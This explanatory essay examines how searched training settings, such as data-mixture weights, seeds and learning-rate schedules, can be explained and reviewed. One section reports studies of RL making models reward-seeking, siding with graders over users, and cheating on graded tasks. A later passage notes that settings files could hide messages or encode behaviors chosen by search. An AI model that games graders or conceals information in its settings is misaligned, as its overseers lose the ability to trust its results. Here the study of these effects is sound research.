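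The trade-off works as expected when the biographies' share, *r*, is high. As *r* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the training time the smaller model needed to reach a given accuracy rose linearly with 1/*r*. Below 0.4, it rose much faster. At a share of 0.25, the model needed more than twice as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

The effect extends from memorizing facts to learning a procedure. The team took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the result with web text. Models learned to calculate slopes only when the modified collection exceeded a certain share of the mixture or the model exceeded a certain size.

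### Why the jump happens, and how to predict it

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by capacity. A model with a fixed number of weights can store only so much information, and they assume that long training uses this capacity in whatever way lowers the total loss most. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the total loss by *r·p*, where *p* is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it by (1 − *r*)·*v*, where *v* is the resulting improvement on web text. The model therefore learns the biographies only if

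r·p > (1 − r)·v

Suppose, in made-up units, that *p* is 5 and *v* is 3. When biographies have a share of 0.3, a bit of capacity used for biographies is worth 1.5 and a bit used for web text is worth 2.1, so all the capacity goes to web text. At 0.4 the values are 2.0 and 1.8, so the model starts storing biographies. The switch happens at 0.375. Every biographical fact is equally common, so they all become worth storing at the same point. The model keeps storing them until it has them all, or until it has taken so much capacity from web text that web text is again the better use of the next bit.

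Larger models have already picked up the common patterns in web text, so *v* is smaller for them. Loss on web text usually follows a power law, C + A·M^(−α), where *M* is the model's capacity and *C*, *A* and α are constants. The slope of that curve gives *v*, and for small shares the threshold becomes

r_threshold ∝ 1/(p·M^(α+1))

To test this, the team split 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with very different frequencies, and looked for the frequency at which models of each size stopped recalling them. They measured α from the loss on web text alone and got about 0.283. The theory therefore predicted that the threshold frequency would fall in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.283, and the measured power was 1.152. The agreement is fairly good, given that the prediction used no results on biographies. At the measured power, doubling a model's size lets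 it learn facts less than half as common.

Weaker evidence comes from three families of public models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Larger models in each family could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the relationship roughly followed a power law. The team had to estimate popularity from Wikipedia page views because nobody outside the companies can count how often a fact appears in the training text.

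So developers can predict the threshold if they know the share, the size of the model and the number of facts that compete for space within the source. Discarding data can improve recall. At shares where the 410-million-weight model had recalled almost none of the full set of biographies, the team removed half of them at random, which made the remaining ones appear twice as often. Recall rose to 37%. Keeping 56% of the biographies gave 40%, but keeping 62.5% put each one below the threshold again, and recall fell back to almost nothing.

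Rewriting the text can have an even larger effect. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues added very short versions of the main facts, such as a name, a birth date and an occupation on one line. They held the share at 0.1, so that line in the settings file would have been the same in every case. When the short versions amounted to a tenth of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at three tenths it learned 20 times as many.

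These experiments exaggerate how sharp the change would look in an ordinary training run. Real sources contain facts that appear at many frequencies, so each fact has its own threshold and the total rises more smoothly. Developers also rarely take close to 40% of the text from a fact-filled source. In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, all such sources together supplied less than 5%.

The result points to a weakness in proxy searches. A proxy with 30 million weights may be too small to learn anything from a source that a model with 7 billion weights would learn well. The search would then treat the source as useless and give its share to other sources.

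### Can a training mixture shape a model's aims?

Recall is fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether a data share can change what a model tends to pursue. Most research on this concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The tasks come in sets called environments. The list of environments and each one's share of training are as readable as domain weights.

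Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will score highly and acts accordingly.

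An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works through a simple version of the argument. A trick that suits one environment gets reinforced only there, but if reasoning about the grader carries over between environments, success in any of them strengthens it everywhere. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training included enough different environments. The number required grew roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

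The simulations assume that reward-seeking gives the model an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. They also treat every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, which the post lists among its unrealistic assumptions. One commenter objected that reasoning about the grader has a downside, and that training may not favor it if it only works by drawing on skills that each environment teaches anyway. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which discusses a wider family of such motivations, also says they are far from certain to arise.

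Studies of real models have found conflicting evidence on whether RL produces reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with published checkpoints of Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither study directly tests the prediction about variety, because both compared earlier and later stages of training rather than more and less varied training. If the prediction is right, the effect will be easy to miss in review, because most people would see a longer list of environments as an improvement.

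In an experiment reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness to its usual RL training. These conversations made up only a small share of the data, but the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for things like honesty and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking in other areas. Few people would predict that effect from seeing that health data had a mixture weight of a few percent.

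The effects of bad data don't necessarily spread in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but in ordinary conversations it refused harmful requests as reliably as the normal version did. It complied only when the researchers presented the request as a graded task. A reviewer who predicted from the list of environments that the model would be worse in general would have been mostly wrong.

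A team at Texas A&M University came closer to varying a data share when it trained four small language models on different proportions of short, popular, attention-grabbing Twitter posts and longer, less popular ones. The Good Men Project's *AI Can Get 'Brain Rot' Like Humans Do* reports that the short, popular posts mainly caused the models to skip steps in their reasoning, and that later training on better text did not fully reverse this. The posts changed how the models reasoned, but did not clearly change their aims.

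Predicting such effects takes measurements of the model as well as its settings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics to forecast how a behavior will change during RL. If a fraction π of attempts show the behavior, and their average advantage in score over the alternatives is Ā, then each batch of training strengthens the behavior by

Δθ = κη·π·Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behavior that appears in 2% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gets the same push as one that appears in 20% with an advantage of 0.05. Someone has to sample from the model to find π and Ā, because neither is in the settings file.

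A behavior can also spread without improving the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy system where the reward depends on an action's quality and ignores a second trait. With the same reward function, the trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. If no available action showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

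RL can have thresholds as well. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models, the largest with 85 million weights, on puzzles where the right action was rare at first. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The team could predict which would happen from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the action. If one group in a hundred contained a win, a run would need about 3,500 groups to reach that point. The learning rate and the optimizer moved the threshold, so changing either one could turn a likely success into a likely failure.

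### How little the numbers contain

The settings themselves hold very little information, despite these large effects. For the DoReMi mixture from The Pile, it is possible to calculate an upper limit on the amount.

The mixture has 22 domain weights, each written to four decimal places, and they sum to one. Choosing a mixture is therefore like dividing 10,000 units of 0.0001 among 22 domains. Line up the units and place 21 dividers among them, and each arrangement gives a different mixture. The number of arrangements is

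10,021! / (21! × 10,000!) ≈ 2^214

A choice among 2^214 possibilities carries at most 214 bits, or about 27 bytes. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, about 600 million times as much. Much of that space doesn't hold knowledge. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, which would be 16 billion bits for this model, still about 75 million times as much as the mixture.

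The limit depends on how precisely the shares are written. With two decimal places, the same 22 shares would carry at most 77 bits, and each extra decimal place would add about 70 bits. With unlimited decimals there would be no limit, since someone could encode a whole book in the digits of a single share.

The extra digits would soon stop affecting the model, however. The run in the sample settings file uses about 51 million sequences. Moving 0.0001 of the weight from web text to code would replace about 5,000 of them, but moving 0.00000001 would replace only half a sequence on average. Very long decimals could hide a message for someone who reads the file, but the message would have almost no effect on training.

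The search itself may further limit how much information the scores can contribute to the chosen mixture. If a program draws 512 mixtures at random and returns the one that scores best, the scores determine only which of the 512 it returns, a choice that takes nine bits to specify.

A setting that holds very little information can have a large effect because it selects among outcomes that the data and the training code produce. Choosing one of the four biography shares takes two bits, and at a share of 0.4 the model recalls roughly 5 million facts. The setting doesn't contain those facts, which come from the biographies.

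The random seed is an extreme example. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model with RL and let it choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. There were 60 runs, half with one wording of the reward question and half with another. All started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, and within each half only the seed varied. Every run ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one style resembled that of a party loyalist, and another was hyphenated nonsense. Picking one of 30 seeds takes fewer than five bits. Anyone can read the seed, but no one could predict from it what kind of model would result. Zhong calls this a toy project, and an ordinary reward would probably leave much less room for chance.

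Nobody can write a detailed set of behaviors into 214 bits if the data and code can't already produce them. But someone could train many models with different seeds or mixtures and keep the settings of the one that behaved as they wanted. A search over a million candidates can find an outcome that only one in a million produces, and recording which one takes about 20 bits. A file's size alone is therefore a weak guide to how carefully people should review it.

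### What a tuned value can reveal about private data

A few bits can also be enough to reveal whether someone's records are in the training data. Suppose a hospital tunes a model on patient records and publishes the weight decay that scored best. The best value is 0.1 if the data includes one patient's unusual record and 0.01 if it doesn't. Anyone who had the other records could repeat the search on them and compare the result with the published value to learn whether that patient was included.

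The usual protection against this is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in one record, and *A* is the training program, then for every set of possible results *S*

Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Training programs can achieve this by adding random noise to each update.

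But the guarantee often covers only the final training run, not the runs that developers used to choose its settings. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed that setting hyperparameters from non-private runs can leak private information, even if the final run is private. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the leak is modest if every candidate run is differentially private. Their method makes the number of trials random.

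*Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) points out that private tuning methods usually raise ε considerably compared with training without tuning. It proposes tuning on a random subset of the sensitive data and extrapolating the best values to the full dataset. In the paper's experiments, this consistently gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy, and took less computation. As with a proxy model, the saving depends on the extrapolation being right.

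## Can a searched value be explained afterwards?

When a search returns a learning rate of 0.001, the people who ran it may know only that it scored best. They can look for a reason afterwards in the trial results, in new experiments or in theory. They might find that the learning rate produced most of the improvement and the other settings very little, or that any rate from 0.0008 to 0.0013 works about as well and anything above 0.003 is much worse. They might also find that larger steps overshoot because the loss curves too sharply early in training. Each finding takes a different method, and only the last explains why the value works.

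### Which settings mattered

The standard tool for finding out which settings mattered is functional analysis of variance, or fANOVA. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, introduced a fast way to apply it to hyperparameters. The program takes the scores from a finished search and fits a random forest, a collection of decision trees that predicts the score for any combination of values. It then divides the variation in the predicted scores among the settings. The share for setting *i* is

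share of *i* = Var over xᵢ of [average score at xᵢ] / total variance of the scores

To get the average score at a learning rate of 0.001, the program averages over all values of the other settings. If this average hardly changes between learning rates, the learning rate gets a small share. Whatever the settings' individual shares don't account for comes from interactions, where a combination does better or worse than the separate effects would suggest.

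Hutter and colleagues found that a few hyperparameters account for most of the variation, even when there are many. *This is SParTA* (2026) applies the same variance shares to particle physics, without the random forest. Across 30 versions of a model, the number of layers accounted for 44.4% of the variation in how well the model separated two kinds of particle jet. No other setting accounted for more than 12.5%, and about 27% came from interactions between settings or was unexplained.

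*Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) separates the question of which hyperparameters matter from the question of which values work, and it uses fANOVA only for the first. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out that fANOVA also doesn't show whether to raise or lower a setting.

The shares also depend on the range of values people chose to search. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example of two settings. Suppose the first setting has two possible values and the second has ten. Each has one good value, which adds 1 to the score. The settings matter equally, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because random draws rarely pick the one good value in ten. A team could make the second setting look even less important by adding more bad values to its range.

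HyperSHAP divides up an improvement instead of a variance. It starts from a default configuration and measures the score ν(S) after changing only the settings in a group *S* to their searched values. It then applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The program first works out what each group contributes beyond its smaller subgroups:

m(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · ν(L)

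Here |S| is the number of settings in the group. Each setting then gets an equal part of the contribution of every group it belongs to:

φ(i) = Σ over groups S containing i of m(S)/|S|

Here is an invented example with two settings:

| Settings changed from the default | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| Learning rate only | 76% |
| Weight decay only | 72% |
| Both | 80% |

The learning rate adds 6 points alone and weight decay adds 2, but together they add 10. The extra 2 points come from the combination, so each setting gets credit for one of them. This gives the learning rate 7 points and weight decay 3, which add up to the full 10.

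The ablation version divides the credit for the values that the search chose. The tunability version defines ν(*S*) as the best score achievable by tuning the settings in *S* and leaving the rest at their defaults. Wever and colleagues applied both to a language model. Under ablation, the initial learning rate received most of the credit. Under tunability, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important, and their effects overlapped. The learning rate did produce most of the improvement in that configuration, but a search that tuned the momentum instead could have done nearly as well.

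The HyperSHAP paper also compares its method with fANOVA on two datasets from a tuning benchmark. Each method picked the two most important settings, and a new search then tuned only those two. The searches guided by HyperSHAP's tunability scores found better values throughout. This is only modest evidence, because the comparison used just two datasets and the test rewards exactly what tunability measures. Still, it suggests that a team deciding what to tune should look at possible gains instead of variance.

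The number of groups doubles with every added setting, so 14 settings have 16,384 groups. Measuring tunability takes a separate search for each group. Wever and colleagues therefore use a surrogate's predictions in place of real training runs. They prove that if the predictions are off by at most ε, the Shapley values are off by at most 2ε.

A surrogate model can change a lot during a search. One that was examined at several points in a search of 6,000 trials showed many large interactions early on, most of which later shrank. One of the two most important settings showed up as important only about a quarter of the way through, so a team that had stopped before then would have explained its result differently.

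A credit of 7 points shows that the learning rate was worth changing from its default, but not why the search selected 0.001 instead of 0.0012. Both methods have a further problem with domain weights, because changing one share always changes at least one other.

### How the score changes around the chosen value

Mao and Du get around that problem with a Scheffé model, a formula that statisticians use for recipes. They fitted it to RegMix's 512 proxy runs. If the shares of the domains are x₁ to x_K, the predicted loss is

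Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σ over pairs i < j of βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Each βᵢ is the loss that the formula gives for domain *i* alone. Without the second sum, the loss for a mixture would be a weighted average of these values. βᵢⱼ measures how far the loss for a pair of domains departs from that average, and a negative value means mixing the two gives a lower loss than the average.

Suppose web text alone gives a loss of 3.5, scientific papers alone give 4.5, and their pair coefficient is −2.6 (invented numbers). If *x* is the web share, the predicted loss is

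3.5x + 4.5(1 − x) − 2.6x(1 − x)

The loss is lowest, at 3.25, when the web share x is 0.69. A reviewer can explain why the share is neither 0.5 nor 1. Web text is the better source on its own, but adding some papers helps. The formula also shows how precisely the share must be set. If differences in loss below 0.01 are too small to measure, any web share from 0.63 to 0.75 is as good as 0.69.

RegMix's 17 domains form 136 pairs. Including the pairs clearly improved the fit. Mao and Du then used a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left 63 pairs. The domains worked better together in 51 of these and worse in 12. The four largest coefficients by magnitude were for Pile-CC paired with ArXiv (−2.62), PubMed Central (−2.36), the legal collection FreeLaw (−2.31) and GitHub (−2.24). All four of Pile-CC's partners looked poor on their own. Mao and Du conclude that web text is valuable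 mainly for how it complements other sources.

That conclusion fits the formula better than it fits the larger models, since Pile-CC alone did nearly as well as RegMix's mixture in Liu and colleagues' benchmarks. The lowest single-domain coefficient belongs to Enron emails, which taken literally would mean that a model should train only on office email. Mao and Du warn against reading the coefficients this way. RegMix drew its mixtures around the domains' natural sizes, so few of them can have contained much email, and the formula is probably extrapolating a long way.

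For choosing among mixtures, though, the formula does about as well as LightGBM, which is much harder to interpret. On 64 mixtures for 1-billion-weight models, the formula's predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.975 with the real one and LightGBM's had 0.962, a difference too small to show that either is better. On small models LightGBM was ahead, with 0.990 against 0.937.

A formula with 80 coefficients is still hard to take in at once. The penalty strength, which determines how many coefficients remain, was also chosen by search. An automated test selected 0.000014, close to the lowest value allowed, so a slightly different search might have given a shorter or longer explanation.

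The best runs for explaining a mixture may also differ from the best runs for finding one. Mao and Du calculated which mixtures would be most informative for their formula, and most of the shares came out near 0, 0.5 or 1. Training on one domain alone gives information about βᵢ, and training on an even mix of two does so for βᵢⱼ. By their measure of prediction accuracy, sets of randomly drawn mixtures were only 7% to 8% as efficient. A developer would seldom want to train a large model on half legal documents and half chat logs, but training a small model that way could help explain a share.

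The formula shows that web pages and scientific papers complement each other, but it doesn't show what a model learns from both that it wouldn't learn from either alone.

### What theory explains about learning-rate schedules

Researchers know more about why learning-rate schedules work, and they usually explain warmup by the curvature of the loss. Under the 1/L rule for gradient descent, a more sharply curved loss requires smaller steps. If the curvature is high at the start and falls as the model improves, the learning rate should therefore start low and rise.

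Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, turned this idea into a formula. They measured curvature while training language models with three optimizers and found that it fell roughly with the square of Δ, the gap between the current loss and the lowest achievable loss. They then proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training makes steady progress with the learning rate

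η = Δ / (D·(K₀ + K₁Δ + K₂Δ²))

Here *D* limits how far the weights can be from the best ones, and the three *K* constants describe the curvature. With *D*, K₀ and K₂ set to 1 and K₁ set to 0, the formula gives these rates as training closes the gap:

| Gap Δ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The learning rate rises and then falls, though nobody put a warmup into the formula. The length of the rise depends on constants that a team has to measure for its own model.

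The usual explanation of decay is noise. Each batch is a random sample of the training text, so its gradient is partly random. At a high learning rate the weights keep jumping around a good solution, and lowering the rate lets them settle. Naganuma and colleagues point out that curvature and noise explain why both phases help, but neither determines their exact shape.

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, showed that a fairly simple theory can go further. It covers convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and has no false bottoms. Neural networks are not like this. For a constant learning rate, tuned as well as possible, the theory guarantees that after *T* steps the average loss is above the minimum by at most

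(D·G/√T)·√(1 + H), with H ≈ ln T + 0.58

where *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and *G* limits the size of the gradients. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero over the last part of training, called the cooldown, the factor √(1 + H) gives way to one that doesn't grow with *T*. For a run of 200,000 steps, a constant rate has a factor of about 3.7, and a cooldown over the last fifth of the run lowers it to about 2.7. The same calculation reproduces the sudden drop in loss that developers see when a cooldown begins.

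The theory also gives rules for changing the base learning rate. The best rate is proportional to 1/√T, so doubling the sample file's run to 400,000 steps would mean lowering the peak from 0.001 to about 0.0007. For a cosine schedule, the best base rate is about twice that for a constant rate with a short cooldown. But nobody can calculate the 0.001 itself, because *D* and *G* are unknown for a real model. A team has to find the base rate by search at least once, and can then use the theory to adjust it for other runs.

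Theory also offers some guidance on when to begin the decay. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, divide the final loss into what the model hasn't yet learned and the noise left by its training steps. A high learning rate reduces the first part but adds to the second. In their mathematical model, it is best to decay the rate from the start on an easy task, but to keep it high for most of the run on a hard one. The best decay curve follows a power of the remaining training time, with an exponent that depends on the model's capacity.

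They also prove that the exact curve often doesn't matter. Any curve that falls fast enough near the end makes the loss shrink at the best possible rate as runs get longer, provided the peak is tuned. A result like this gives a reviewer a reason not to ask for an explanation of the curve's exact exponent.

Together, these accounts cover the following parts of a schedule:

| Part of the schedule | What theory gives | What a team still has to measure or search for |
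|---|---|---|
| Warmup | A reason to raise the rate while curvature falls | The length, which depends on the model's curvature |
| Decay | A reason to lower the rate toward zero by the end | The starting point, which depends on the task |
| Base learning rate | How to adjust it for a longer run or a different cooldown | Its value for at least one run |

The theories differ on some points. In the convex theory, with a well-tuned base rate, the best schedule decays from the first step, even on a hard task. Schaipp and colleagues also leave out warmup. Their theory covers plain gradient descent, but most of their experiments use Adam. They say they cannot explain why a theory of convex problems matches neural networks so well.

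### DoReMi's entropy hypothesis

The best-known proposed explanation for a learned data mixture is Xie and colleagues' account of how DoReMi's mixture could lower perplexity even on domains that lost most of their text. It relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. A model needs few examples to learn a domain with very low entropy. More examples hardly help on a domain with very high entropy, because its text is close to random and an untrained model already treats all tokens as about equally likely. DoReMi can therefore move training text from both extremes to the domains in between, and what the model learns there may also help it on the others.

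They illustrate the idea with three tiny domains, each using the same three tokens. In the first, the same token always appears. In the second, the tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the third, all three are equally likely. The model estimates the probabilities for each domain separately, starting from the guess that all tokens are equally likely. After *n* examples from a domain, its expected squared error is

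(n·H + Δ)/(n + 1)²

where *H* measures how unpredictable the domain is and Δ measures how wrong the starting guess was. In the third domain the guess is exactly right, so Δ is zero and the error is lowest with no examples at all. A few random examples would only mislead the model.

In a simulation with 500 examples, DoReMi returned weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. Putting these shares into the formula gives lower errors for every domain:

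| Domain | Error with equal shares | Error with DoReMi's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same token | 0.000024 | 0.000017 |
| Probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0015 |
| All tokens equally likely | 0.0040 | 0 |

The hypothesis explains the zero very well, and it explains why the second domain gets more than the first, but it doesn't explain the 0.39. Any mixture that splits the third domain's examples between the other two would also lower all three errors. The total of the three errors would be lowest if the first domain's share were about 0.16. DoReMi isn't designed to minimize that total, and it averages its weights over the whole search, so the 0.39 depends partly on how the search works.

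Real domains are also harder to sort. A collection of medical abstracts has predictable phrases and unpredictable names, and it shares vocabulary with other domains, which the toy example leaves out.

### When a rule replaces the search

People sometimes explain a complicated searched result by showing that most of it is unnecessary. In 2018, researchers at Google introduced AutoAugment, which searched for ways to alter training pictures, such as rotating them or changing their colors, to give an image classifier more varied examples. For one common dataset, the search returned a readable list of 25 pairs of operations. Each operation had its own probability and strength, but nobody had a good reason for each number.

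A year later, an overlapping team introduced RandAugment, which chooses operations at random with equal probability and applies them all at the same strength. A small grid search was enough to set the two remaining numbers, which were how many operations to apply to each picture and how strongly. RandAugment matched or beat AutoAugment on standard tests. Since classifiers did just as well without AutoAugment's probabilities, asking why an operation had a particular one would have been mostly pointless.

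The simpler method had a single strength setting, which made it easy to test how the best strength varied with model and dataset size. Larger models and larger datasets worked best with stronger alterations, so a strength that AutoAugment had found with a small model on a small dataset could be too weak for the full task, a mistake that was hard to see in the long list.

Teams may also no longer need to choose a warmup length. Riabinin and colleagues turned their formula into a program that decides during training when the warmup should end. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned warmup in every one of their language-model tests. A team using it could delete `warmup_steps: 2000` from the settings file, but would have to supply an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. The results weren't very sensitive to that estimate, and a reviewer can judge its reasonableness more easily than that of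 a 2,000-step warmup.

### Can an explanation fit any value?

People usually explain a searched value after seeing it, so they could probably have explained a different value just as well. DoReMi's smaller proxy model cut the share of PubMed Abstracts, which someone could have explained by saying that medical abstracts are too predictable to need many examples. The larger proxy raised the share, and the same person could have explained that by saying the abstracts have medium entropy. Someone could also have explained the parts of Prime Intellect's recipe that were slowing training.

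The best way to test an explanation of a searched value is to use it to predict the best value in a new setting before anyone runs the search there. Schaipp and colleagues did this with their convex theory. They calculated that switching from a 20% cooldown to decay over the whole run should about double the best base learning rate. When they trained a language model with 124 million weights at many learning rates, the measured ratio matched the prediction almost perfectly. The full decay also ended with a slightly lower loss, 2.954 compared with 2.966.

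The theory also predicts that when a run of 50,000 steps is extended, the learning rate should fall to 52.5% of its old value for a run twice as long and to 37.5% for one four times as long. Using these rates improved the loss by about 0.01 over keeping the old rate, as much as training 6% to 7% longer would have done. These are small gains on small models, but the theory fixed the rates in advance, and they could easily have been wrong.

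Naganuma and colleagues saw no clear change in the best base learning rate when they varied the length of their language-model runs. This counts somewhat against the 1/√T rule, though the rates they tried were spaced too widely to show a small shift.

Li and colleagues tested a looser prediction, that harder tasks favor a later decay. They trained the same kind of network on the same pictures for two tasks. The best schedule for sorting the pictures into 100 classes spent the last 40% of the time after warmup on decay, while the best schedule for separating animals from everything else began to decay as soon as warmup ended. These results match the prediction, but each is an average of only three runs, and both tasks used the same peak learning rate. Under the convex theory, a shorter decay can also be best when the peak isn't tuned for the task. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence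 that the task matters than that their explanation is right.

An explanation of a searched value has to imply something that a reader could work out without the fitted program. Gu and colleagues' capacity theory, for example, predicted how the threshold for learning facts would fall in larger models. LightGBM predicts the ranking of data mixtures very well, but its accuracy doesn't explain why the web share has the value it does.

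Researchers could test explanations of data mixtures in a similar way. If web text is valuable mainly because it complements papers and code, adding it should help much less in a mixture that has neither. If the entropy hypothesis is right, a team should be able to measure the entropy of a new domain and predict whether DoReMi will raise or lower its share. The team would need to write down the prediction, and the result that would count against it, before starting the search.

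## What record of the search does a reviewer need?

To test an explanation of a searched value, a reviewer has to know what else the search tried, but the settings file contains only the winning value. The rest belongs in the team's search record, which covers the search code, the range of values tried, the scoring rule, the budget and the results of all runs.

### Can outsiders inspect the runs?

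People outside a company can inspect the runs behind some of these numbers but not others. Where they cannot, the reason and the remedy differ from one search to another.

Some developers withhold the runs. Anyone can download the final weights of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, but not its training data. Ettinger and colleagues note that its developers also haven't released the base model, the version from before the later training stages. Outsiders therefore can't look up its domain weights or the mixtures that were tried and rejected. Alibaba has a commercial reason for this, since a competitor could copy a good mixture from a few lines. Only the company, or an auditor it lets in, can fix the problem.

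Other runs may no longer exist. Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments, but the finished script reflects only the 20 useful changes. A record of the other 680 exists only if somebody saved the log. METR ran into this kind of gap with failed attempts at the nanoGPT speedrun. A disclosure rule can't recover deleted runs, so a team has to decide to keep them before the search begins.

A third group of runs is public but too large to read line by line. Chen and colleagues published the swarms from their Olmix experiments, and the dataset card on Hugging Face describes 36 of them, with well over 1,100 proxy runs. One of the score files covers 110 tasks. A reviewer can load the whole collection, which is only 12 megabytes, into a program.

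Repeating all 512 proxy runs in Olmix's largest swarm would also take less than half the computation of training one target model. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by its number of training tokens. Each proxy had 30 million weights and trained on 3 billion tokens, while each target model had 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens.

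A university could afford to repeat the proxy search, but probably not the final run needed to check the mixture at full size. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, and that mostly covers applying the finished recipe, not the research that led to it.

Researchers often leave the search out of their papers without meaning to hide it. Political scientists examined 64 papers that used machine learning and appeared in three of their field's leading journals between 2016 and 2021. Only 13 gave both the final hyperparameters and an account of the tuning in the paper or its appendix. Another 15 gave the final values without the tuning, which is about as much as a settings file provides, and 34 gave neither.

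### How can an honest report mislead?

The same political scientists showed that tuning only a favorite method can make a comparison misleading. They trained four kinds of classifier to recognize tweets about election violence and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right tweets with few false alarms. With default settings, a convolutional neural network did best on tweets from Venezuela, at 0.319. After the team tuned all four, the neural network came last at 0.304, behind a random forest at 0.479, a support vector machine at 0.465 and a naive Bayes classifier at 0.308.

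The method that had been best was now last. A paper that tuned only the random forest or only the support vector machine would have reported the tuned method as the winner, and all its numbers could still have been correct.

Unequal search budgets cause a similar problem. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary by chance from run to run, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 10 runs will be about 0.015 above the true average and the best of 100 about 0.025 above it, so the method with more trials will seem better by about 0.01. Retesting each method's best settings with new seeds would remove this advantage.

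The range can also decide the result. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers on CIFAR-10 pictures. When they tuned only the learning rate, plain gradient descent beat Adam. They then also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's update:

η·m/(√v + ε)

Adam's ε usually just prevents division by a number close to zero, so most people leave it at a tiny default. When the search included ε, Adam did about as well as the other optimizers, and the original conclusion no longer held.

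Cooper and colleagues eventually settled on a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² for ε. With ε that large, √v hardly matters and the update is nearly (η/ε)·m, so Adam caught up by behaving much like ordinary gradient descent with momentum. A reader could work this out from the winning values, but not from the accuracy alone.

A significance test would not have caught the problem, because it checks whether chance could explain the difference between two sets of results, not whether searching a different range would have changed them. Repeating the original search exactly would have reproduced the misleading answer.

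The center of the random draws can matter in the same way. Chen and colleagues drew swarms of random mixtures around three centers. Centering the draws on the natural shares or on a promising mixture led to final models with nearly the same error, 0.765 and 0.763 bits per byte. Centering them on a weaker mixture gave 0.797. A reviewer told only that the mixtures were random would not know which center was used.

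#### The formal argument

Cooper and colleagues treat the problem as a question of logic. They imagine a demon that wants to mislead a reader about which algorithm is better. The demon can run searches with any range and any seed, and can delete results it doesn't like, but it can't control the random numbers that each seed produces. Its expected running time is limited to *t*.

Let *p* be a claim such as "gradient descent beats Adam", and let B*p* mean that the reader concludes *p*. The symbol ◇ₜ means that the demon can reliably bring something about within time *t*. The reader is safe from deception if

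not (◇ₜ B*p* and ◇ₜ B(not *p*))

A comparison passes this test only if the demon could not lead the reader to both a conclusion and its opposite. The Adam comparison fails because one search supports *p* and another supports its opposite.

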